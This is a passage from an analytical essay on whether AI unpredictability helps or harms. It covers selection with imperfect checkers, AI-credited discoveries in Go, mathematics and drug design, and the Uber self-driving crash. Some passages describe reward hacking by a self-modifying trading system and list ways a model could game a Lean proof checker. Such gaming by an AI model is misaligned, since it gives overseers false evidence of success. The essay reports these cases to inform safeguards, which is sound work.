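| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 |

A perfect checker given ten slogans does better than the poor checker given a hundred, and nearly as well as the poor checker given a thousand. Improving the checker may therefore be a better use of effort than generating more attempts.

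The formula also shows when more variation is worthwhile. If the baker raises the temperature and the spread doubles, the gain from ten slogans rises from 1.54 to 3.08 with a perfect checker, but only by 0.77 with the poor checker. A higher temperature may also make the average slogan worse, so with the poor checker the change is worthwhile only if the average falls by less than 0.77.

When nobody selects the best outputs, more variation lets through more bad results as well as more good ones. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot sends its first answer straight to the customer, and answers three or more standard deviations below the mean in quality are dangerous. In a normal distribution, 0.13% of answers are that bad. If the spread doubles and the mean stays the same, the danger threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and 6.7% of answers fall below it, about 50 times as many. Excellent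 answers become more common by the same factor, but they don't help the customers who receive dangerous ones.

Generating more varied answers and using a poor checker to choose among them can improve the average answer while making disasters more common, so a company that measures only average quality could miss the added danger. If the pharmacy doubles the spread, generates ten answers and sends the one that a checker with r = 0.5 rates highest, the average answer improves by 1.54 of the original standard deviations. But the chance of a dangerous answer is about 0.6%, roughly five times the chance when the chatbot sent a single answer with the original spread.

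Real attempts may also be less varied than the formula assumes. If a language model misunderstands the request in the same way every time, the baker gets ten versions of one mistake, and choosing the best of them hardly helps. Selection also works only when failed attempts waste little money and do little harm, which is true of the baker's slogans but not of an engineer's bridges.

The attempts can also exploit weaknesses in the checker. Santos-Lang's *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* describes a machine for trading on financial markets that repeatedly changes its own rules. One part, the mutator, alters the rules unpredictably. The machine then runs the old and new rules in simulated trading and discards whichever makes less profit. Santos-Lang writes that each generation of rules can make more profit than the last but never less. This is true only in the simulation. If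 the simulation ignores trading fees, for example, the machine may settle on rules that trade constantly and lose money in a real market. This is the same problem as reward hacking, and it becomes more likely as the machine tries more rules.

The selection argument is strong when a good checker is available, but it supports variability rather than unpredictability in general. The baker gains just as much if she knows the probability of every slogan in advance. A designer could get the same benefit without randomness by deliberately producing ten very different designs. The argument also gives no reason to think we benefit from not knowing how a network works or which hidden faults its random seed has given it.

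### Should machines follow today's rules?

Some decisions need consistency more than new ideas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the program is never given an applicant's race, but the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. It may be nearly impossible to find out why if the program is a complicated neural network. With a decision tree, which is a branching series of explicit questions, an auditor may discover that the program uses addresses and penalises people who were born or used to live in very poor areas.

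Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case for predictability is about the people a system governs, not its designers. They compare it to *stare decisis*, the principle that judges should follow past decisions. They argue that this principle is useful, even though it ties the law to the past when it could be improved, because people can only make plans and contracts if they know how courts will treat them. A mortgage applicant is in a similar position. If she knows the bank wants a 10% deposit, she can save for it, but she can't prepare for a rule nobody can state.

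They also want systems that are hard to manipulate. In their example, a smuggler might hide a pistol from an airline luggage scanner by placing an object of a certain shape next to the gun. Finally, they want it to be clear who is responsible for a failure. They worry that officials who already hide behind procedures will find a computer an even better excuse.

Santos-Lang, who has worked as a designer of computer systems, has defended neural networks and genetic algorithms (which develop programs through repeated mutation and selection). He argues that the norms of any age must be able to change, and that people have been less vulnerable than machines to criminal hackers because they don't conform perfectly to norms.

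Santos-Lang sorts machines and people into four types by how they make decisions. "Institutional" machines follow fixed rules, like a calculator. "Negotiators" adopt whatever has worked best so far, and "relational" machines favour those closest to them in a network. "Gadflies" produce alternatives from a source of novelty such as a random number generator, and are "forever unpredictable". He argues that a society needs all four. After studying eight religious texts, including the New Testament, the Quran and the Tao Te Ching, he concluded that they share several teachings that keep the types in balance, including that inherited norms are probably imperfect.

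The chapter *Moral ecology approaches to machine ethics* (2015) suggests building diverse teams of machines instead of many copies of one machine modelled on the best individual human. It gives the example of a nurse who can specialise in personal care because other workers look after standardisation and profitability.

The worry about norms is reasonable, because a system that perfectly reproduced the moral views in its training data would preserve their faults. Evans's group trained a model on old bird names and it took on 19th-century views, which is a small example of what this could look like. But that model was a neural network, and its unpredictability did not protect against outdated views, since what surprised its makers was that it became more old-fashioned than they intended.

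Moral change also doesn't require unpredictable machines. Courts sometimes overrule earlier decisions, and parliaments change laws after public argument, usually with notice. A random departure from a norm is no more likely to be an improvement than a step backwards, so someone has to judge which departures to keep. This is another case of selection, and people will disagree about the checker. If a bank tests random changes to its lending rules on real applicants, the failed changes harm those applicants.

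Santos-Lang notes that gadfly machines usually work as parts of larger systems that limit what they can do, so the two sides are closer than they seem. A bank could use an unpredictable program to suggest new lending criteria, then test them for fairness and publish the ones it adopts, so that applicants could read the rules used to judge them. This would satisfy most of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for, but not fully satisfy Santos-Lang, who wants software to be capable of "intractable disagreement", as successful human teams are.

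### Is an unpredictable machine harder to attack?

The security argument is plausible in one respect, since anyone who gives orders to a machine that always obeys can exploit it. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, many volunteers obeyed an experimenter who told them to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Those who refused were harder to exploit, but they had a reason for refusing. A machine that disobeyed at random would not be as safe, because it would carry out some harmful orders and refuse some harmless ones.

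Santos-Lang gives a different reason for variety, based on blood types. A population with several blood types will survive more kinds of plague, because different types resist different diseases. If 1,000 airports use the same luggage scanner, and smugglers have a 10% chance of finding a way to fool it, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 airports are exposed at once. If the airports instead use ten kinds of scanner, 100 of each, and each kind has its own independent 10% chance of failing, it is practically impossible for all of them to fail. But the chance that at least one kind fails rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, which helps a smuggler who needs only one weak airport. The average number of exposed airports is 100 in both cases.

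Deliberate randomness can also protect against an opponent. If ticket inspectors check trains in a fixed order, people without tickets can avoid them. If the inspectors pick trains at random, people can't, even if the railway announces that it checks one train in ten. Only the choice of train is unpredictable, and passengers still know the rules and the penalty.

Matthies, Schlonsak and colleagues (2024), in *FlyAI*, claim that less predictable AI systems are considered safer, and tested whether randomness could improve a program that plays Gobang, a board game in which the aim is to get five pieces in a row. The program was a conventional search program, not a neural network. They made several modified copies and had each play 500 games against the original:

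| Change to the program | Games won |
|---|---|
| Randomly varies how far ahead it looks | 61% |
| Sometimes plays a lower-rated move | 59% |
| Both | 34% |
| Both, with random numbers from a live fly | 68% |

The numbers in the last row came from camera-tracked movements of a fly in a box. Matthies and colleagues suggest that the original program could not counter such unpredictable play. But the version with both changes and ordinary random numbers lost about two-thirds of its games, so randomness alone can't explain the fly's success. The fly's numbers tended to be lower, with a median of 4 on a scale from 0 to 49, compared with 21.5 for the computer's. Low numbers made the program less likely to choose a poor move, so the fly's numbers may simply have disrupted its play less. The result is weak evidence for a claim about security, and Matthies and colleagues warn against unpredictability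 in healthcare and finance unless it is limited and controlled.

For neural networks, the security argument has a more basic weakness. A system is safer if attackers can't predict it, but an attacker may be able to predict a network that its owner can't. For instance, an attacker who has a classifier's weights can calculate adversarial examples that the owner's ordinary tests wouldn't reveal. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's smuggler could likewise know of a flaw that the owner doesn't.

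### Novelty without end

Some researchers want a system that keeps producing discoveries indefinitely, as science and biological evolution have done, rather than just one good result chosen from many attempts. They call this property open-endedness. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) argue that any machine that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks must have it.

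They define it from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict the next ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the design numbered T after seeing only the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later design T′ that is harder to predict:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

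It is learnable if seeing more designs always helps. For any t′ between t and T,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

E stands for the average over any randomness in the system. A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable. Suppose a student who has seen ten designs would predict the 20th with an error of 3 and the 30th with an error of 5. The 30th is harder for her to predict, as novelty requires. If she studies ten more designs and her error on the 30th falls to 4, she has learned something about how the system works.

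The definition excludes noise. A television showing random static is unpredictable in its details, but once a viewer has learned what static is like, her average prediction error stops changing and nothing more is new to her. If the television keeps switching between unrelated channels, she may keep seeing new things, but the earlier channels don't help her predict the next. Neither case is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a mouse, a student and an alien looking at the same aircraft designs. The mouse can't learn from them, and the alien already knows so much about aircraft that it finds nothing new in them, so the system is open-ended only for the student.

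Hughes and colleagues' main example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. During training it kept finding ways of playing that professionals thought unlikely but that could beat them, and players who studied its games improved. It could find such novelty only in Go. Another example, the agent AdA, learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible variations, but its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Their definition strictly requires novelty to continue forever, so they allow systems to count as open-ended for a limited period.

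By this definition, a language model trained once on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended. An observer who learned everything about the collection would eventually find nothing new in the model's output, although no real person could remember enough to reach that point. Hughes and colleagues accept that the argument is weaker for models that developers retrain on new data, or that combine ideas from new inputs and have some outside way of testing the results.

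The definition gives advocates of unpredictability a better goal than randomness, because it requires people to be able to learn from the surprises. But people can learn from a result they didn't foresee, and only foresight counts as predictability in Taddeo and colleagues' sense. A player can take as long as she likes to understand a strange chess opening produced by an open-ended system, but if the system produces instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, an explanation afterwards may come too late.

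Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should deal with this before they deploy such systems. Their central point is that a safety check can go out of date. Suppose inspectors estimate the expected harm of a system's next products and find it below an acceptable limit, ε. If R is the harm they would expect from a given product with what they know at time t, the check fails when

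$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \varepsilon$$

where A_t′ is an earlier product and A_t* a later one. A hundred harmless chemical recipes would not show that the ten-thousandth was harmless, because the system is supposed to move away from what it has already produced.

Sheth and colleagues also point out that an ordinary system trained to maximise a fixed reward is likely to do things that earn a high reward. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to play for a win. An open-ended system often has no fixed goal, so its developers can predict neither the steps it will take nor the result. Guidance that worked early on may also stop working as the system acquires new skills.

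The formula describes how a safety check can fail, but novelty alone does not mean the check will fail. A program that composed surprising piano music for a century would satisfy the definition of open-endedness and would probably never hurt anyone, because it could produce only piano music. The risk depends on what the system can produce or do, and on whether someone checks each product before anyone uses it. Such checking is much harder for a system that designs chemicals or runs its own code than for one that plays Go.

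Hughes and colleagues take the danger seriously. They write that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design" and that people need to understand the products to oversee them. They regard this understanding as necessary for usefulness as well as safety. If the products become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for those people. And without guidance, a system exploring all of mathematics or all possible proteins might produce obscure theorems or useless proteins. They describe steering such a system towards a goal without ending its open-endedness as an unsolved problem.

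## What discoveries has it contributed to?

People have credited neural networks with new ways of playing Go, faster algorithms, possible antibiotics and proofs about old mathematical conjectures. To tell whether unpredictability helped in a particular case, we need to know whether the designers could have foreseen the result, whether variability was part of the method, and what checked the output. In some of the best-known cases, nobody foresaw the result, but variability contributed little to it.

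### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and DeepMind reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000.

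AlphaGo could choose a move it had rated so unlikely because that rating was only a starting point for its search. One network, trained on games between strong human players, suggested moves. Another, trained on games AlphaGo had played against itself, estimated who was winning. The search looked ahead from the suggested moves and spent more and more of its time on those that led to good positions. Move 37 got a low score from the first network but did well in the search.

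DeepMind's engineers could not have predicted AlphaGo's move 37, just as Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its moves. Variability helped during training, when AlphaGo had to learn from many different games, but it had little effect on move 37 because AlphaGo played whichever move its search had examined most. The only check on the move was the result of the game, which is weak evidence about a single move because a strong player can win despite a poor one. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely as move 37, and AlphaGo replied badly and lost.

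The effect on human players is better evidence that such moves were valuable. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. Human moves became markedly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from previously recorded play more often, and their new moves were more likely to be good than new moves had been before.

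Players score higher under this method when they agree with a Go program, so part of the improvement may come from memorising openings. It is also unclear from the timing how much came from AlphaGo's famous games and how much from the training software that professionals soon had at home. Still, the players learned from moves they had not expected, as Hughes and colleagues require of a useful surprise.

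### Programs that improve by trial and error

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses variability much more directly. It looks for better computer programs in a repeated cycle:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a piece of code that scores any version automatically.
2. The system picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
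3. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs each changed program and scores it.
5. The system stores the promising versions, including some that differ from the current best, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary way takes 64, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method both to combine the blocks and to multiply them takes 7 × 7 = 49.

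Saving one multiplication matters more than it seems to, because the method also works on blocks within blocks. If a method multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with m multiplications, the number it needs for large n × n matrices grows roughly as

$$n^{\log_4 m}$$

The exponent is about 2.807 for m = 49 and 2.792 for m = 48. Mathematicians already knew methods with lower exponents, but those are faster only for impractically large matrices.

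Nobody at DeepMind could have written down the 48 multiplications beforehand, but anyone can check them exactly by multiplying out the algebra. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that they tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

### Antibiotics and a disputed enzyme

Laboratory experiments take much longer than checks run by code, so drug designers have to discard nearly all their candidates before testing any. In *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to De Novo Antibiotic Design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) used software to generate over 36 million possible compounds in two ways. For gonorrhoea, the software built molecules around a small chemical fragment that seemed promising. For *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes skin and blood infections,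 it designed molecules freely.

| Target | Compounds generated | Made in the laboratory | Active against bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonorrhoea | About 7 million | 2 | 1 |
| *S. aureus* | Over 29 million | 22 | 6 |

Neural networks predicted which compounds would kill bacteria. The researchers also removed compounds that looked toxic or too similar to existing antibiotics. About 80 candidates for gonorrhoea remained, but chemical suppliers could make only two. One compound from each group then reduced infections in mice, but neither has been shown to work in people.

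Variability was essential because the team needed millions of different molecules to choose from. The novelty was partly deliberate, since the researchers had told the software to reject anything close to a known drug. They could not have predicted the structure of a successful compound, but predicting which candidates were likely to work made the search practical. Only about one compound in 1.5 million reached the laboratory, and seven of the 24 tested there were active.

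Credit is less clear for an enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (Reuters, 2026) reported the company's account. *The New York Times* then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings included the central idea, the Copenhagen group may have known the result before Anthropic did.

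### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematicians can check a proof without building or testing anything, and in 2026 they had many to check. In May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points is placed on a sheet of paper. Erdős thought that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement, but the model found a better one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Will Sawin puts the gain at roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, where Erdős's conjecture allowed practically none.

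Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof. One of them, Thomas Bloom, explained why people had missed it. A mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, try to move his construction into more elaborate number systems, and know a specialised theory about those systems. Few people met all four conditions. Bloom thought the model did, because it could work on a problem for a very long time and had broad technical knowledge. This explains why specialists did not foresee the result, and the explanation does not depend on chance.

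A single success doesn't show how often such attempts fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". They mention one earlier project that reported both numbers. Its researchers ran a proof-searching agent on 353 statements of Erdős problems and settled nine.

To measure success under fixed conditions, the research organisation Epoch AI had Bloom choose 68 especially interesting and hard Erdős problems. None had a known solution in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model could try each problem once and spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

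Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, which give a rare look at variability in real discoveries. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

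Mathematicians had failed to solve Problems 74 and 126, but Astra solved them every time. Someone who had seen the first few successes could have predicted the next with some confidence, even without understanding the proof. So a dependable process can produce a result that is new to mathematics.

The other three problems look more like cases where repetition helped. If an attempt succeeds a third of the time, three independent attempts have a 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%, chance of at least one success. But every success on these problems cost more than the original limit of $300, and Epoch AI had also varied the way the agent worked. The bigger budget may have mattered more than the extra attempts. For most of the remaining problems, two to five attempts produced no solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, which is a fairer measure of the cost of the five solutions than the few hundred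 dollars spent on each successful attempt.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, introduced a much larger set of results, with 722 manuscripts from an internal model grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, or about one family for every eleven problems, although a family can contain several results.

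OpenAI reported that most of the results came from one prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The company ran the model on thousands of problems without knowing which ones it would solve, but if OpenAI's report is accurate, it did not usually make many attempts at the same problem and keep the best.

The checking was uneven. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped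 researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals out of 722 is not a reliable error rate, because nobody has yet read all of the manuscripts closely, and some are very hard to read. Infobae quotes another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, who thought some of the texts were "AI slop" that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them.

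Some of the results have firmer evidence. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them by OpenAI's release. Extrapolating from Astra's two solutions at the start of September would have badly underestimated what a different model could do five weeks later. However, the conditions differed, since OpenAI could choose its own budget and was not limited to results it could prove in Lean.

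### A result nobody announced

The most striking claim of an unforeseen discovery came from a paper that OpenAI published on 24 November. According to its title, the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. AlphaEvolve had lowered the same kind of number for one small case. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed something else in the argument that may matter more.

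It concerns how many logic gates a circuit needs to tell whether a list contains any duplicates. Earlier proofs for comparable problems on general circuits had shown only that the number of gates must grow at least in proportion to the length of the list, n. The new argument appears to show that a circuit needs at least

$$n(\log n)^a$$

gates, for some positive constant a. The extra factor grows very slowly, but researchers had been trying to get beyond simple proportion since the early 1970s. Zamir thought it unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result before publication.

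According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), he also told New Scientist that it might raise the odds of someone eventually settling P versus NP from 1% to perhaps 5%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check.

OpenAI's designers seem not to have foreseen this result or recognised it when they had it. It was useful only because two specialists closely read a long and difficult text. The Lean check covers part of the work on matrices but not the whole circuit result. A separate preprint of 4 December sets out the same kind of bound, but it has not been peer reviewed either, so the discovery is still unconfirmed.

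### What a formal check can miss

Lean rules out many mistakes that a tired human referee would miss, as long as it is checking the right statement. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model could cheat by proving a similar but easier theorem, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, adding the conclusion as an assumption, or switching off part of the checking. Their software therefore compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy and rechecks the whole proof somewhere the model cannot reach.

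A correct Lean proof may still leave people unsure what the model has discovered. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Variability made checking harder here, because the argument in the paper is not the one the computer checked.

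Credit for this result is also disputed. Infobae reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied the allegations.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, later announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He had worked on the proof with Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups checked the proof's 17 million lines of Lean code and announced "full confidence" in it a day after its release.

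The claimed proof built on earlier human work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, so he found a chain of mathematical transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in them. He did not publish the full written version, which runs to more than 250,000 pages, because he considered it unreadable. If the proof is right, mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have learned very little about why.

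### How new are the ideas?

A solution that surprises readers may already have been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how the claim was refuted. Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, pointed out that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful but was not a discovery.

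It is often hard to tell whether a model has contributed a new idea. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Adamczewski and Bloom note that human solutions to open problems also tend to combine existing ideas, and that experts may need a long time to tell an important new idea from a repackaged old one. Choosing unsolved problems, as they did, guarantees that a model can't copy a complete answer, but not that its answer contains a new idea.

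In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran a controlled experiment comparing the novelty of research ideas from people and a language model. They had 49 natural language processing researchers write proposals, and a language model write proposals on the same topics. They put all the proposals into the same style and format, and 79 researchers rated them without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The reviewers rated the model's ideas slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference was not conclusive.

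The team used the model to generate thousands of ideas per topic, removed the near-duplicates, which made up most of them, and ranked the rest automatically. Each human expert submitted one idea, not necessarily their best. The study therefore compared heavily filtered model ideas with ideas that people wrote in a limited time.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from a person or the model. After this work, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

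Both studies used models from 2024 and covered a single field, so they don't show what a current model would do. Their more lasting lesson is that experts' first impressions of a proposal can be a poor checker of its quality. Experts reading a proposal were impressed by novelty that did not hold up after 100 hours of work. A laboratory that chose its projects by those impressions would have wasted much of the benefit of varied attempts, as in the bakery example.

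### Do search and checking deserve the credit?

A sceptic could accept every success so far and still deny that unpredictability contributed to any of them. AlphaEvolve tried many programs, the antibiotic researchers tried many molecules, and strict tests removed the failures. On this view, surprise is only a person's reaction to the results that passed.

Success also depends on the quality of the proposals being checked. In Epoch AI's test, all five models had the same tools, budget and proof checker, but four of them solved nothing. Novikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by disabling parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time. The results got worse when they used only a smaller language model or stopped the system from building on its earlier programs. These findings suggest that what the networks had learned was useful, but they don't show that unpredictability helped, since a network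 can propose good ideas without being erratic.

The extent of the search is often unknown, so it is hard to say how much credit the search should get. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, one of its researchers acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many, how much human guidance the model had received or what the failures had cost. The number of attempts matters because a system that solves ten of 20 problems is very different from one that solves ten of 2,000.

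The strongest argument for unpredictability is that tighter control would have prevented some discoveries. If DeepMind's engineers had allowed only moves that a professional would consider, AlphaGo could not have played move 37. Their next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Similarly, a research assistant that always deferred to expert opinion would have tried to prove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is false. In these cases, the designers fixed the goal and the test but left the method open.

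This supports giving a system freedom to search, but not making its behaviour unreliable or obscure. Variability is easier to test separately. An experimenter could give the same model many attempts at the same problems, with the same budget and checker, and change only how much the attempts differ. Epoch AI's repeated attempts come close to this, but the budgets and the agent's setup also changed, so it is unclear how many of the three extra solutions came from variability.

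## What harm has come to people who relied on the outputs?

A wrong proof wastes some of mathematicians' reading time if someone catches it. A wrong output does more damage when a driver, customer or lawyer relies on it before anyone catches the error. A pedestrian has died, a bereaved traveller has lost money and courts have fined lawyers in cases that people often blame on AI. In most of them it is hard to tell how much unpredictability was to blame.

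### Which harms count?

A harm counts as evidence against unpredictable networks if the network's output caused it, the developer had not anticipated it when checking the network, and someone suffered a loss.

If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a convincing letter from a bank and gets one, the victim's loss is real, but the chatbot did what its user wanted. If a company knows that its car can't recognise cyclists at night and puts it on the road anyway, a better forecast of the car's behaviour wouldn't have helped, because the company already knew about the fault. And if an engineer throws away a bizarre answer before anyone uses it, the answer harms nobody.

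For the second condition, it makes more sense to ask whether the checks covered that kind of failure than whether anyone foresaw the exact output. Hardly anyone can foresee the exact words of a chatbot's reply, so almost any mistake would meet that standard. A developer who knows that a model sometimes invents book titles has anticipated the next invented title, even without knowing what it will be. If a developer misses something that an ordinary test would have found, neglect is a better explanation than anything about neural networks.

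### Uber's fatal test drive

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, far from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

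The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then had to decide what she was and where she was going:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
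| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changing labels were so damaging because the software treated her as a new object each time the label changed and ignored where she had been before. Anyone who had watched her for two seconds would have seen her walking steadily across the road, but the software kept starting again from a single position, which is not enough to work out a speed. The software also did not allow for pedestrians who meant to cross away from a crosswalk, so even with the right label it would have had to infer from her movement that she was crossing.

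When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, another rule delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the human operator time to take over. After the delay, the car still could not avoid her within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften a collision. It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

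The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also criticised Uber, which had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the Volvo radar might interfere with Uber's. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators, and had no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing. The NTSB listed the pedestrian's drug use and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests as further factors.

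The loss is clear, and the labels contributed to it. The NTSB notes that self-driving software relies on machine learning, but its account of the crash covers the labels and the rules that used them, not how the software arrived at each label.

The crash largely fails the second condition. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported meeting people who crossed between junctions, and its training course prepared operators for this. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels, but Uber's engineers had delayed the brakes for fear of false alarms, so they already knew that the software made mistakes. A design that kept the woman's earlier positions could have handled the unstable labels far better.

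Uber later changed the software to keep those positions, allow for people crossing anywhere and brake without the delay. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But the new version also labelled the woman correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much the other changes would have achieved alone.

### Air Canada's chatbot

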